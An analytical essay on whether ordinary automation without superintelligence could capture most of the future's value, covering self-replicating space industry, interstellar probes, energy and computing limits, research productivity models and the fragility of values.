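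They begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. They assume that a third of the power survives collection and transmission, and that a tenth of what survives is used to launch material off the planet, with the rest going to refining and waste. Launching takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, so the remaining 300 megawatts can launch about a million tonnes a year. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh about 4 kg per square metre and take five years to make and put in orbit. The first square kilometre therefore provides the material for about 670 more in its first five years. Six such rounds of growth take about 30 years and produce enough collectors to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance, with most of the planet used up in the last four years.

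This calculation accounts for energy, material and delay, but it puts no limit on the supply of diggers, refineries and launchers. They would also have to multiply 670-fold every five years, which means doubling roughly every six months. If they doubled once a year, as in NASA's design, the estimate would move back towards 62 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that, over the long term, people can copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task that anyone can perform. They expect self-replicators and AI within the next few millennia "one way or another", and count programmed cells or modified animal brains as possible routes. Neither assumption involves superintelligence. But sceptics of automation dispute the second assumption, so the Mercury scheme can't be used as evidence against them.

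### What breaks the exponential

Growth on the surface runs out of room about halfway. A NASA seed covers some 11,300 square metres, so about 3.4 billion of them would cover the Moon, and doubling every year reaches that number in the 32nd year. After that, the industry has to dig down or expand beyond the Moon.

Energy is a problem only locally. A factory on the ground can use only the sunlight that falls there, but far more is available in space. Factories with the combined mass of Mercury, drawing as much power per tonne as the NASA seed, would use about 1.5% of the Sun's output. Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity would require 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

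Waste heat is a more serious limit, as the title of one critique of the scheme, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, suggests. Removing most of the planet in four years would take about 1.4 × 10^22 watts of launch power. If just 1% of that ended up as heat in the ground, every square metre of the surface would have to radiate nearly 2 megawatts, which requires a temperature of about 2,400 kelvin, hot enough to melt the iron in the ground under the machines. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge a related worry about how to cool the core, and suggest that its heat might help power the project.

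The machines can avoid overheating the planet by working more slowly. If they can tolerate 600 kelvin (about 330 °C) and the collectors shade the planet from the Sun, the surface can radiate about 7 kilowatts per square metre. At that rate, dismantling the planet would take about a thousand years if 1% of the launch energy were wasted there as heat, and about a hundred thousand years if the waste equalled the launch energy. Large radiators would shorten both times. Heat therefore turns the final doublings into a long period of steady work, but the delay is small for a civilisation that lasts a billion years.

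Transport gets harder because different materials are in different places. Metals are plentiful in the asteroid belt, while water, carbon and nitrogen are most abundant in the outer Solar System, and the ice at the Moon's poles is limited. Metzger and colleagues plan to send 72 tonnes of equipment to the belt on six spacecraft, which need about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, or nearly 20 tonnes for every tonne delivered. That ratio is manageable for seed equipment that will multiply when it arrives, but it would be a heavy burden for an industry that had to import a scarce element for every new factory. A designer can often substitute a common element, as the NASA group did, but usually with some loss of performance.

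Needing even the last few per cent of parts from Earth can stop growth much earlier than any of this. At 96% closure, each copy of a 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes from Earth. After 20 doublings there are about a million factories, and the next doubling needs about 4 million tonnes. Metzger and colleagues put the cost of launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit at $10,000 and assume that landing a kilogram on the Moon requires launching four into orbit. The shipment would then cost about $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Even at $1,500 a kilogram, the lowest launch price they expected in the near future, it would cost about $25 trillion. They found that computer chips alone, even though they weigh little, would become too expensive to send within a few decades.

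A growing industry needs nearly complete closure as a whole, but its factories can depend on one another. Metzger and colleagues point out that businesses on Earth don't copy themselves, and that even living species depend on a network of others. One laboratory could make chips for the entire Moon. This makes the engineering easier than for a self-contained replicator, which would need a bulky chip plant inside every copy.

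### How fast could robots build robots?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and Rose Hadshar set out the idea of an "industrial explosion" in a 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines replicate autonomously, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

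The first two phases depend on having more labour, and more of it automated. The third depends on inventions nobody has made yet, which superhuman research would presumably bring much sooner. Very short doubling times become conceivable in the later stages of such an explosion, with technology well beyond ours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that if advanced technology produced useful robots that could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies, industry might double at a similar rate.

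Binder (2026), who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asked in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* how much automated labour could achieve alone. He supposed that AI could do any job a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost, and could therefore operate robots. He assumed no superintelligence or new technology. In this report's terms, his machines are at the upper edge of ordinary automation.

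Binder then used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment each owned. Today the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, because extra factories are useless without extra workers to run them. If robots did the work, nearly all output could go into building more capacity. He found that output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. Output would double every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

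Reaching that point takes longer because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. In his model of the transition, electricity generation first doubles after about four years, then again after another two. Minerals would not delay growth for long, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of production much.

Some published figures are shorter, but they are payback times, which apply only while somebody else sells the parts and buys the labour. Nobody would do either on Mercury. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that humanoid robots costing $100,000 each and working about five times as many hours as a person could earn enough to double their number in six months. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, and so pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or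 about six weeks. Binder's yearly doubling is the better guide, because it includes the power stations, steelworks and chip plants that the robots need.

His tables describe industry on Earth, where waste heat would soon limit growth at this rate. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If nuclear reactors supplied all of it, then after 12 or 13 doublings they would release as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. Solar power would delay the problem, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but the supply of sunlight is limited. Either way, most of the growth in 62 doublings would have to happen off Earth.

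If superhuman research cut the doubling time from a year to a week, 62 doublings would take 14 months. Saving about 61 years could decide a war or a race between companies, but it would make almost no difference to how much matter the civilisation could use over a billion years.

### Robots in 2026, and the case against them

Robots are still a long way from running an economy. Binder reported in August 2026 that current systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. Cotra and Lee agreed in their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, that manufacturers were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots weren't very useful yet.

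Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks the main thing robots lack is better control. Binder agrees, noting that people have used remotely operated arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and to perform surgery, so a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Even a clever robot wouldn't be worth having if its elbow motor wore out every week, whereas a human body heals and can work for decades.

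In mathematical terms, Lee's point about repair is that a population of machines grows only if each one, on average, helps to make more than one replacement before it breaks down for good. A factory that takes a year to copy itself will shrink if its machines last six months, but wear hardly matters if they last 20 years. The lunar designs don't need machines that last nearly as long as humans do. In Metzger and colleagues' model, most machines were scrapped after one two-year generation, and the industry still grew. Even two years would be hard to achieve, because the robots would be digging in abrasive lunar dust, and today's robots can't yet last that long in a warehouse.

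Unplanned faults are harder to deal with. Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, and he argues that the remaining work is scattered, so if a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. Binder replies that people freed from all other work could do what remains. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining task.

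This is a good reply for an economy on Earth but a much weaker one for Mercury, because growing 20-fold takes between four and five doublings, while Mercury would take 62. If a million engineers could each look after a thousand lunar factories, together they could manage a billion, which one factory would reach after about 30 doublings. To manage a whole planet's mass of factories, each engineer would have to look after more than three trillion, so the machines would have to repair almost every fault themselves. In a digital-minds future, copies of an emulated engineer could do the repairs instead. A narrow-machine future would need extremely reliable ordinary automation or would have to settle for fewer factories.

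Lee also doubts that anyone has written down all the knowledge that industry depends on. If all semiconductor workers vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Even if Lee is right, ordinary people would restart the plants within decades, which is a short delay compared with the long-run future.

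*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an illustrative economy that automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap of about 80 years results from assuming, in effect, that physical work takes about ten million times as much computation as cognitive work and that computing capacity grows by 22% a year. If capacity doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink to 23 years.

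Cotra said that AI and its machines could more likely than not sustain and expand themselves without human help within ten years. Lee gave this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Only the chance that it never happens matters much for the long-run future. But neither forecast assumes that AI stays below superintelligence. Cotra expects large increases in general intelligence, and Lee says that enough smart AI would probably figure something out. Both would presumably give "never" a higher chance if superintelligence were excluded.

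Even if machines could never replicate without either people or superintelligence, that would not rule out a replicator that includes people. The world economy already makes all of its own parts from raw materials, and no one who works in it is superintelligent. Armstrong and Sandberg make the same point about a spaceship that carries human couples, a large database and a factory. Such a system would be heavy and slow, and it would need room and food for its crew. If it grew only as fast as a population increasing by 2% a year, it would double every 35 years, and 62 doublings would take about 2,200 years.

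## Could the missing inventions be made without superintelligence?

An industry that had dismantled Mercury and collected all the Sun's light would still be using only one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. To use most of the resources within reach, a civilisation would also need ships that can travel between galaxies, better ways to get energy from matter, and far more efficient computers. If it wanted as many people as possible, it would need minds that run on those computers.

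Scientists already understand the physics behind some of these inventions, and only the engineering is missing. For others, someone would first have to find out whether they can work at all, and it is harder to say whether more time would be enough.

### Other stars

Spreading from the Sun to the rest of the Milky Way multiplies the available stars by about 10^11, and it requires no new physics. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is leaving the Solar System at about 17 kilometres a second. At that speed, a probe would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star and about 1.8 billion years to cross the Galaxy. At 1% of the speed of light, it would cross the Galaxy in ten million years.

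*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) calls the time needed to settle the Galaxy the Fermi-Hart timescale. The paradox is that this time is so much shorter than the age of the Galaxy that somebody else should have arrived by now, but as far as we can tell, nobody has. Perhaps nobody else is out there, but the lack of visitors is also weak evidence that settling the Galaxy is harder than it looks.

Durability is probably the hardest part. A probe has to work after thousands of years of cold and radiation, then find ores in a planetary system that no one has explored. Spaceflight is less than a century old, so no spacecraft has run for even that long. But this is an engineering problem, and a slow civilisation could keep sending probes until some worked.

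### Other galaxies

Speed matters much more for travel between galaxies, because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies probes from Earth could reach at three speeds. For each speed, the table lists their count and the mass a probe would need when it starts braking for each kilogram it lands.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Mass per kg landed, ideal fusion rocket | Mass per kg landed, ideal antimatter rocket |
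|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 105 kg | 1.7 kg |
| 80% | 762 million | 11,000 kg | 3 kg |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | about 5 million tonnes | 14 kg |

The masses follow from the relativistic rocket equation:

starting mass ÷ landed mass = ((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))^(c/2u)

Here v is the probe's speed, c the speed of light and u the speed of the exhaust. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy, so even a perfect fusion engine could expel exhaust at no more than about 12% of light speed. A perfect antimatter engine would emit pure light. The table's figures are pessimistic for the farthest galaxies, since the expansion of the universe also slows a probe relative to the galaxies it is approaching.

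The probe needs to carry fuel only for braking, because a launcher that stays at home accelerates it. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching probes with electromagnetic guns powered by the solar collectors around the Sun. To reach half the speed of light while accelerating at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe would need a track about 14 million kilometres long, nearly 40 times the distance to the Moon.

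The Sun supplies enough energy to launch even heavy probes. Suppose each one lands 500 tonnes, the mass of Freitas's self-replicating design, and brakes from 80% of light speed with an ideal fusion engine. Launching one to each of the 762 million galaxies would take about 21 years of the Sun's total output, ignoring losses. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 30-gram replicator, and launching those would take less than a minute of that output. A replicator that small would need manufacturing on a nearly molecular scale, which only living things can do today. A civilisation that never developed such manufacturing could still send the heavy probes.

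Dust is a harder problem. At 80% of light speed, a speck weighing a millionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of about 14 kilograms of TNT. Sending several probes to each galaxy and shielding them would help, but nobody has tested a shield at anything like this speed.

Reaching 99% of light speed would require antimatter or a way of braking without fuel, such as a magnetic field that drags against the thin gas between the stars. Physicists have made antimatter for decades, but the total would weigh far less than a milligram. A civilisation that had neither and was limited to 80% of light speed could reach about 19% as many galaxies as one that travelled at 99%, if its machines survived journeys of billions of years.

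### Energy from matter

Over its lifetime, the Sun will turn about 0.07% of its mass into light, because it will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen. A civilisation that took stars apart and fused all their hydrogen could get up to ten times as much energy. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but it used heavy forms of hydrogen, which are rare in stars and much easier to fuse than the ordinary kind.

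Matter spiralling into a black hole gives off about 6% of its mass as energy if the hole isn't spinning, and up to 42% if it spins as fast as possible. That is 8 to 60 times what fusion yields. Astronomers see this process in quasars, the bright centres of some distant galaxies, so we already know that it works. The nearest known black hole is more than 1,500 light years away, but a civilisation that had settled the Galaxy could move its industry there.

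Getting the remaining mass out would depend on Hawking radiation, the faint glow that black holes should give off according to Stephen Hawking's 1974 calculation. A hole that evaporated this way would turn all its mass into radiation, releasing about 140 times as much energy per kilogram as fusion, although some would escape as neutrinos, which are hard to catch. Only tiny holes glow brightly enough to be useful. Crane and Westmoreland (2009), in *Are Black Hole Starships Possible?*, considered making holes of around a million tonnes, each smaller than a proton, by focusing gamma rays on a point. Nobody has ever detected Hawking radiation from a black hole, and it is unclear how anyone would feed matter into something so small. This proposal does depend on a discovery, but it would little more than double the energy that a fast-spinning hole already provides.

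### Computers and the minds that run on them

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for a simple arithmetic operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at this limit. If the operation has to erase a thousand bits, chips could become about 240,000 times more efficient before they reached the limit. Running them at the temperature of deep space could make them about a hundred times more efficient still.

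Reversible computing might go further. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid erasing anything by keeping a record of its steps and then running backwards to clear it. Landauer's limit then applies only to correcting errors. The computer has to run slowly to waste little energy, which makes it unattractive to businesses but might suit a civilisation with billions of years available. Nobody has built a large, useful reversible computer or knows how big the gain would be.

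*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) proposed a far larger multiplier. Because erasing a bit takes less energy as the universe cools, a civilisation that hibernated until the distant future could perform about 10^30 times as many erasures with the same energy. Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this holds only if the waste has to go into the cosmic background. They argued that a civilisation could dump it today into any matter still orderly enough to absorb it, and that waiting would not allow more erasures. If they are right, the multiplier mostly disappears, even for a superintelligent civilisation.

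The value of efficient computers depends on whether minds can run on them. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match what a brain does. On H100 chips, that would take about 700 watts. Feeding a biological person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland, which receives around 400,000 watts of sunlight averaged over day and night. Even with these 2022 chips, the same sunlight might support nearly 600 times as many digital people, ignoring losses in the solar panels. With chips 240,000 times more efficient, it would support about 140 million times as many.

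Digital minds depend on discoveries more than any other invention on the list. In 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each connection behaves or changes. A civilisation could instead design digital people from scratch, but it would still have to judge whether they felt anything, and there is no agreed test for that. If they felt nothing, the multiplier would be zero on many theories of value.

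### Small shortfalls multiply

So the largest multipliers seem to need engineering more than discovery, with digital minds as the main exception. Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, thinks that civilisations run by people and by AI could both plausibly reach the best technology physics allows. Soares partly agrees about what that technology would look like. He thinks there is a decent chance that reversible computers wrapped around black holes will turn out to be best, as people already suspect.

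However, a civilisation that comes only fairly close to the limits would still miss most of the resources. One that travels at 50% of light speed and relies on fusion reaches 2.8% as many galaxies as one that travels at 99% and feeds matter to fast-spinning black holes. It also gets 1.7% as much energy from each kilogram, so it ends up with about 0.05% as much energy in total. If it travelled at 80% of light speed and got 20% of the mass out as energy, it would have about 9%. On a linear view, ordinary automation has to come near the limit in each of these technologies to deliver most of the value.

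Some shortfalls are easier to recover from than others. A civilisation that burns its hydrogen slowly can switch to black holes for energy later and lose only the hydrogen it has already burned, but it can't reach galaxies that moved out of range while it was building faster ships.

### If every step is harder than the last

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

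They describe this with a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = a × S × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, a is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that effort stays constant for ever. If A starts at 1 and grows at a rate g to begin with, then after t years:

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of about 3. With constant effort, productivity that starts out growing at today's pace of 1% a year would triple in the first thousand years and reach about 31 times its starting level after a million. If growth instead stayed at 1% a year, productivity would triple in little more than a century and reach that 31-fold level in under 350 years.

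It is unclear whether that would be enough. The online post that called only two futures plausible also predicts that another 500 years of scientific progress would produce molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, even without superintelligence. Growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 150 over those 500 years. In this model, constant research effort would take 110 million years to achieve the same increase. A hundred times as many researchers could do it in a little over a million years, because effort and time are interchangeable in the formula.

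For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of only about 0.2, with transistor density growing at about 35% a year. At those values, constant research effort would multiply density almost two billion times in a thousand years and 10^24 times in a million. That is far more than the size of atoms allows, so physical limits would stop progress long before researchers ran out of ideas.

The million-year figures are unreliable as literal forecasts, because they extrapolate from less than a century of data and productivity doesn't measure how close anyone is to building a starship. They do show that progress can slow without stopping, even in the pessimistic case. A hundred million years is a very long delay by human standards but a small part of the trillions of years that the smallest stars will shine.

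Even a civilisation with superintelligence could not keep growing for ever. In *The future of growth*, Vinding quotes Hanson's calculation that an economy that doubled every 15 years for 10,000 years would grow by a factor of 10^200, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Growth at anything like today's pace must therefore level off soon on a cosmic timescale. A slower civilisation can then catch up, provided that its researchers can make the missing inventions at all.

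### What AI adds to research

Not all the researchers need to be human. Vinding points out in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people have always used their most advanced tools to build the next ones. No engineer could lay out a modern chip by hand, and the software that does it is far better than any person at that one task.

AI has extended this to tasks that used to take scientists years. Jumper and colleagues (2021) described AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, while laboratories had worked out about 200,000 in half a century. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or run a laboratory, so it is clearly ordinary automation.

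AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, is more general. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, a second program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It also sped up part of the training of the language models it runs on, cutting their training time by 1%. AI systems in 2026 are stronger, so these results understate what machines can now contribute.

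In the equation, such systems raise S. If AI did 99% of the research in a civilisation and each human scientist kept working as before, effort would rise a hundredfold, the same increase that cut 110 million years to just over one million. The AI workers would only have to be as good as good scientists. But research that depends on slow experiments wouldn't speed up as much. AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score thousands of attempts, and no one can score a probe meant to last ten million years that way. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty, though it could presumably learn more from each test.

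A civilisation that automates nearly all of its research, including AI research, will find it hard to keep its machines from becoming superintelligent.

### Would human inventors hit a ceiling?

The reader of Soares's essay who gave people a million years to reach the limits of technology assumed that progress would continue, but Bensinger expected it to stop far short of what a Jupiter-sized brain could invent. If Bensinger is right, more time and researchers won't help beyond a certain point. The equation includes no such limit, so it can't show which of them is right.

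No single person knows how to make an airliner, but thousands of specialists can make one by dividing the work. A limit on what humans can invent would therefore have to come from inventions that can't be split into pieces small enough for one person to understand. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained, since they can add memory and speed with tools. A person with enough paper could carry out any computation that a larger mind performs, but might never find out which computation to do.

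Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* gives a reason to suspect that a ceiling exists. Human brains, with about 100 billion neurons, can handle language that combines words into new meanings. Cat brains, with about 100 million by his count, apparently can't, and more cats or more time would not change that. He asks what might become possible with 100 trillion neurons. If there is another threshold like language above us, we might be unable to recognise what we were missing.

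A larger brain might not be enough to cross it. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* discusses whether brains made of neurons face a physical limit of their own, since larger ones use more energy and have to send signals further. Such a limit would hold back biologically enhanced people much more than machines. But signal delay limits machines too. Light takes almost half a second to cross Jupiter, so a computer of that size would work more like many smaller brains exchanging messages than like a single brain.

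History doesn't clearly favour either side. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, notes that groups such as the Spanish conquistadors have dominated others through fairly small advantages in technology and planning, and argues that a large advantage in intelligence would therefore be overwhelming. But the conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, so their example also shows how much a society can gain from accumulated knowledge without its members becoming more intelligent.

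A better test is to look at fields where the physical limit is known. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 how much information a noisy channel can carry, without showing how to achieve it. By 2001, Chung and colleagues had designed codes that, in simulations, needed only about 1% more signal power than his limit. The first practical silicon solar cells, in 1954, converted 6% of sunlight into electricity. The best now convert more than 27%, and the theoretical maximum for a simple silicon cell is about 29%. In both fields, people came close to the limit within a human lifetime. These examples may be unusually favourable, because limits are easiest to calculate for simple systems, and digital minds and 30-gram replicators are far more complex.

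Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how extra computing power affected performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. Performance improved by roughly equal steps each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor. If invention in general works like this, a mind a million times more powerful would be better by some moderate number of steps, and a patient civilisation might achieve most of the same improvement without one. But each of these is a single well-defined task, so the trend may not capture differences in kind between minds, such as language, which a cat might still lack even with a million times the computing power.

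Experiments with AI could eventually provide more direct evidence. Researchers could give a hard design problem to one strong system and to a very large number of copies of a weaker one, with no time limit. If enough copies of the weaker system nearly always caught up, more copies and more time could replace intelligence, and the reader's million years would look generous. If they never made progress on some problems, Bensinger's ceiling would look more likely. It would also help to know how often people can understand a machine's invention once they have seen it. If a narrow program found a design that a civilisation's engineers could understand but would never have found themselves, the civilisation could still copy or maintain it.

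No experiment of this kind could reveal inventions that nobody has thought of. The list of technologies above comes from human physicists, so it inevitably favours things humans can conceive. Soares mentions that new physics might provide unlimited usable energy. If such physics exists and only a superintelligence could find it, the best feasible future would be far larger than any of these multipliers suggest.

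## How much better is the best use of resources than a good one?

A civilisation that had built ships, power stations and computers would still have to decide what to do with them. In the working formula, that decision sets the value per unit of resource, which depends on how many lives (or other good things) each unit of energy supports and how good each one is. Better hardware can enormously increase how many each unit supports, but self-replicating machines can fill a galaxy with mediocre lives as easily as with wonderful ones. If the best use of a star is thousands of times better than a good one, nearly all the value depends on the choice of what to build.

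### Values that are almost right

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that a small mistake about what to aim for could lose nearly all of the future's value. He imagined a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind enjoys feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so it can't enjoy them, though he wasn't sure such a mind could exist. Each has most of what people value, but he thought each would create a universe worth almost nothing. He claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

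Omissions are likely because people value so many different things. In the encyclopedia entry *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky cites the philosopher William Frankena's list, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty, and says that nobody could express it in one page of computer code. He presented the argument at an AI conference in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, published in shortened form as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). There he advised that an AI should learn human values in detail and then reflect on them, because simple designs would not be enough.

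One reader replied that any efficient machine would show boredom, because it has to explore to find good options. But a machine that explores only to find the best option can stop once it succeeds, and Yudkowsky expects most possible minds to do that. People, by contrast, want novelty even when they already know what they like best.

In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later compared values to a phone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits in Yudkowsky's phone number correctly won't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to him.

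Values may not work like phone numbers, though. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that small changes usually have small effects. If the loss grows with the square of the error, for example, and a certain error would lose all the value, an error a tenth as large would lose only 1% of it. Some small changes are still disastrous, such as putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of human values, which would produce the worst possible world. It also matters whether a value is missing or merely added. According to *On the fragility of values*, a machine that pursued complete human values plus a minor unrelated goal would still make a good world. A reply to that post adds that a good thing can be plentiful even if nobody aims for it, just as people emit a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to.

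Yudkowsky directed his argument that value is fragile at AI with badly specified goals, and it doesn't obviously count against a civilisation without superintelligence. People who spread through the galaxy would take boredom and friendship with them. Yudkowsky says that if things go right, the future looks like a galaxy of strange beings trading unimaginable goods. Taken alone, his argument is a reason to fear a misaligned superintelligence more than a future that stays in human hands. To conclude that ordinary automation would also lose most of the value, we would have to show that people with normal human values could miss something as important as boredom.

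### Mistakes that people with human values could make

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) try to show this, starting with history. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and ranks fixed at birth. These practices came from prevailing moral beliefs and weren't forced by scarcity. Often even the victims couldn't easily see that the practices were wrong.

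Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are living through another moral catastrophe now. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. People who reject that example tend to have their own. For opponents of abortion, the catastrophe is more than 70 million abortions a year. For people who think nationality shouldn't affect whose life counts, it is the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. For many religious believers, it is that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. These people can't all be right, but if any of them are, the world is far worse than it could be.

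Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether wealth and freedom would solve the problem. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, who live on Earth or beyond it and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill then look for flaws in this world that its inhabitants might never notice.

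- The population could be far too small. Nobody living in a small, happy society feels the absence of people who were never born.
- People could own digital minds as they own software today. The minds might not suffer, yet be much worse off than they could have been. Giving them full voting rights carries a different risk, because they multiply faster than people and could soon outvote them.
- The society could misunderstand wellbeing. If only conscious experience matters, a civilisation full of striving, art and friendship wastes energy that could have powered machines in a state of bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter for their own sake, the bliss machines are the waste.
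- It could ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs.
- It could fill space with copies of one excellent life when variety was important.

The first of these mostly lowers the share of resources secured, and the rest lower the value of each unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is often no safe option that is great according to most reasonable moral views.

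Splitting resources may be a fairly safe option, however. A civilisation that couldn't decide between bliss machines and rich lives could devote half of its energy to each. It would get at least half of the achievable value whichever was right, provided that value adds up across space and neither use is bad. With ten candidates for the best use, it would get at least 10%. Splitting becomes much less attractive when there are many separate questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and if only the fully correct set is worth anything, splitting resources evenly among them secures about 0.1% of the achievable value. Guessing one set would secure the same amount on average, but with a risk of getting nothing.

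The historical evidence shows that societies make serious moral mistakes without noticing, but we can infer less from it about how much value each mistake removes. A society that makes five mistakes keeps 3% of its potential value if each removes half of what remains, and 59% if each removes a tenth. Moorhouse and MacAskill would count 59% as a mostly-great future. They say only that today's flaws remove "a significant fraction" of modern society's potential value, which fits either case. People also eventually noticed some of these mistakes. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1800, and no country openly defends it today.

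### What happens when flaws multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. If ten factors all score 0.8, the future gets 0.8^10, or 11% of the maximum. If they all score 0.5, it gets 0.1%. A future that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the tenth gets 10%, even though its average score is 0.91. To reach half of the maximum with ten equal scores, each must be at least 0.93.

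In their own version, a future's value is the product of five random scores between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034. The 99.9th percentile, which they use here as the best feasible future, is worth 0.48, so only about 1.6% of futures would reach at least half of that value.

That result depends on the scores being independent, and real ones probably wouldn't be. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds is likely to think carefully about population size too. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average value would be 1/6, or 17%, and about 13% of futures would achieve at least half of the best feasible value. Raising one score could also lower another. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society determined to avoid every moral error might become so overbearing that it destroyed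 the freedom and openness it needed.

Only some goods multiply the value of the others. The number of lives and the value of each one clearly multiply, and if nobody is conscious, most other goods may be worth nothing. But a world without music would presumably lose only part of its value. If value were the average of ten scores instead of their product, ten scores of 0.8 would give 80%, and losing one good completely would lower the total value by at most 10 percentage points.

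Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of someone who has everything but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to the median than to the best lives. This seems right for depression, which can take the enjoyment out of everything else, but it is less clear for poor health in general. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and just over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. These people may have adapted to less than they could have had, but the finding doesn't suggest that one very low score usually ruins a life.

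The number of factors also depends partly on how they are described. Someone could split happiness into health, security and pleasure, turning one factor into three. The answer stays the same if the three new scores multiply to the old one, so that a happiness score of 0.5 becomes three scores of about 0.8. But giving each new factor a score of 0.5 cuts the answer to a quarter just because the list is longer. With a hundred factors at 0.8, a future would be worth two parts in ten billion, and it is hard to believe that anyone could reliably count a hundred independent factors.

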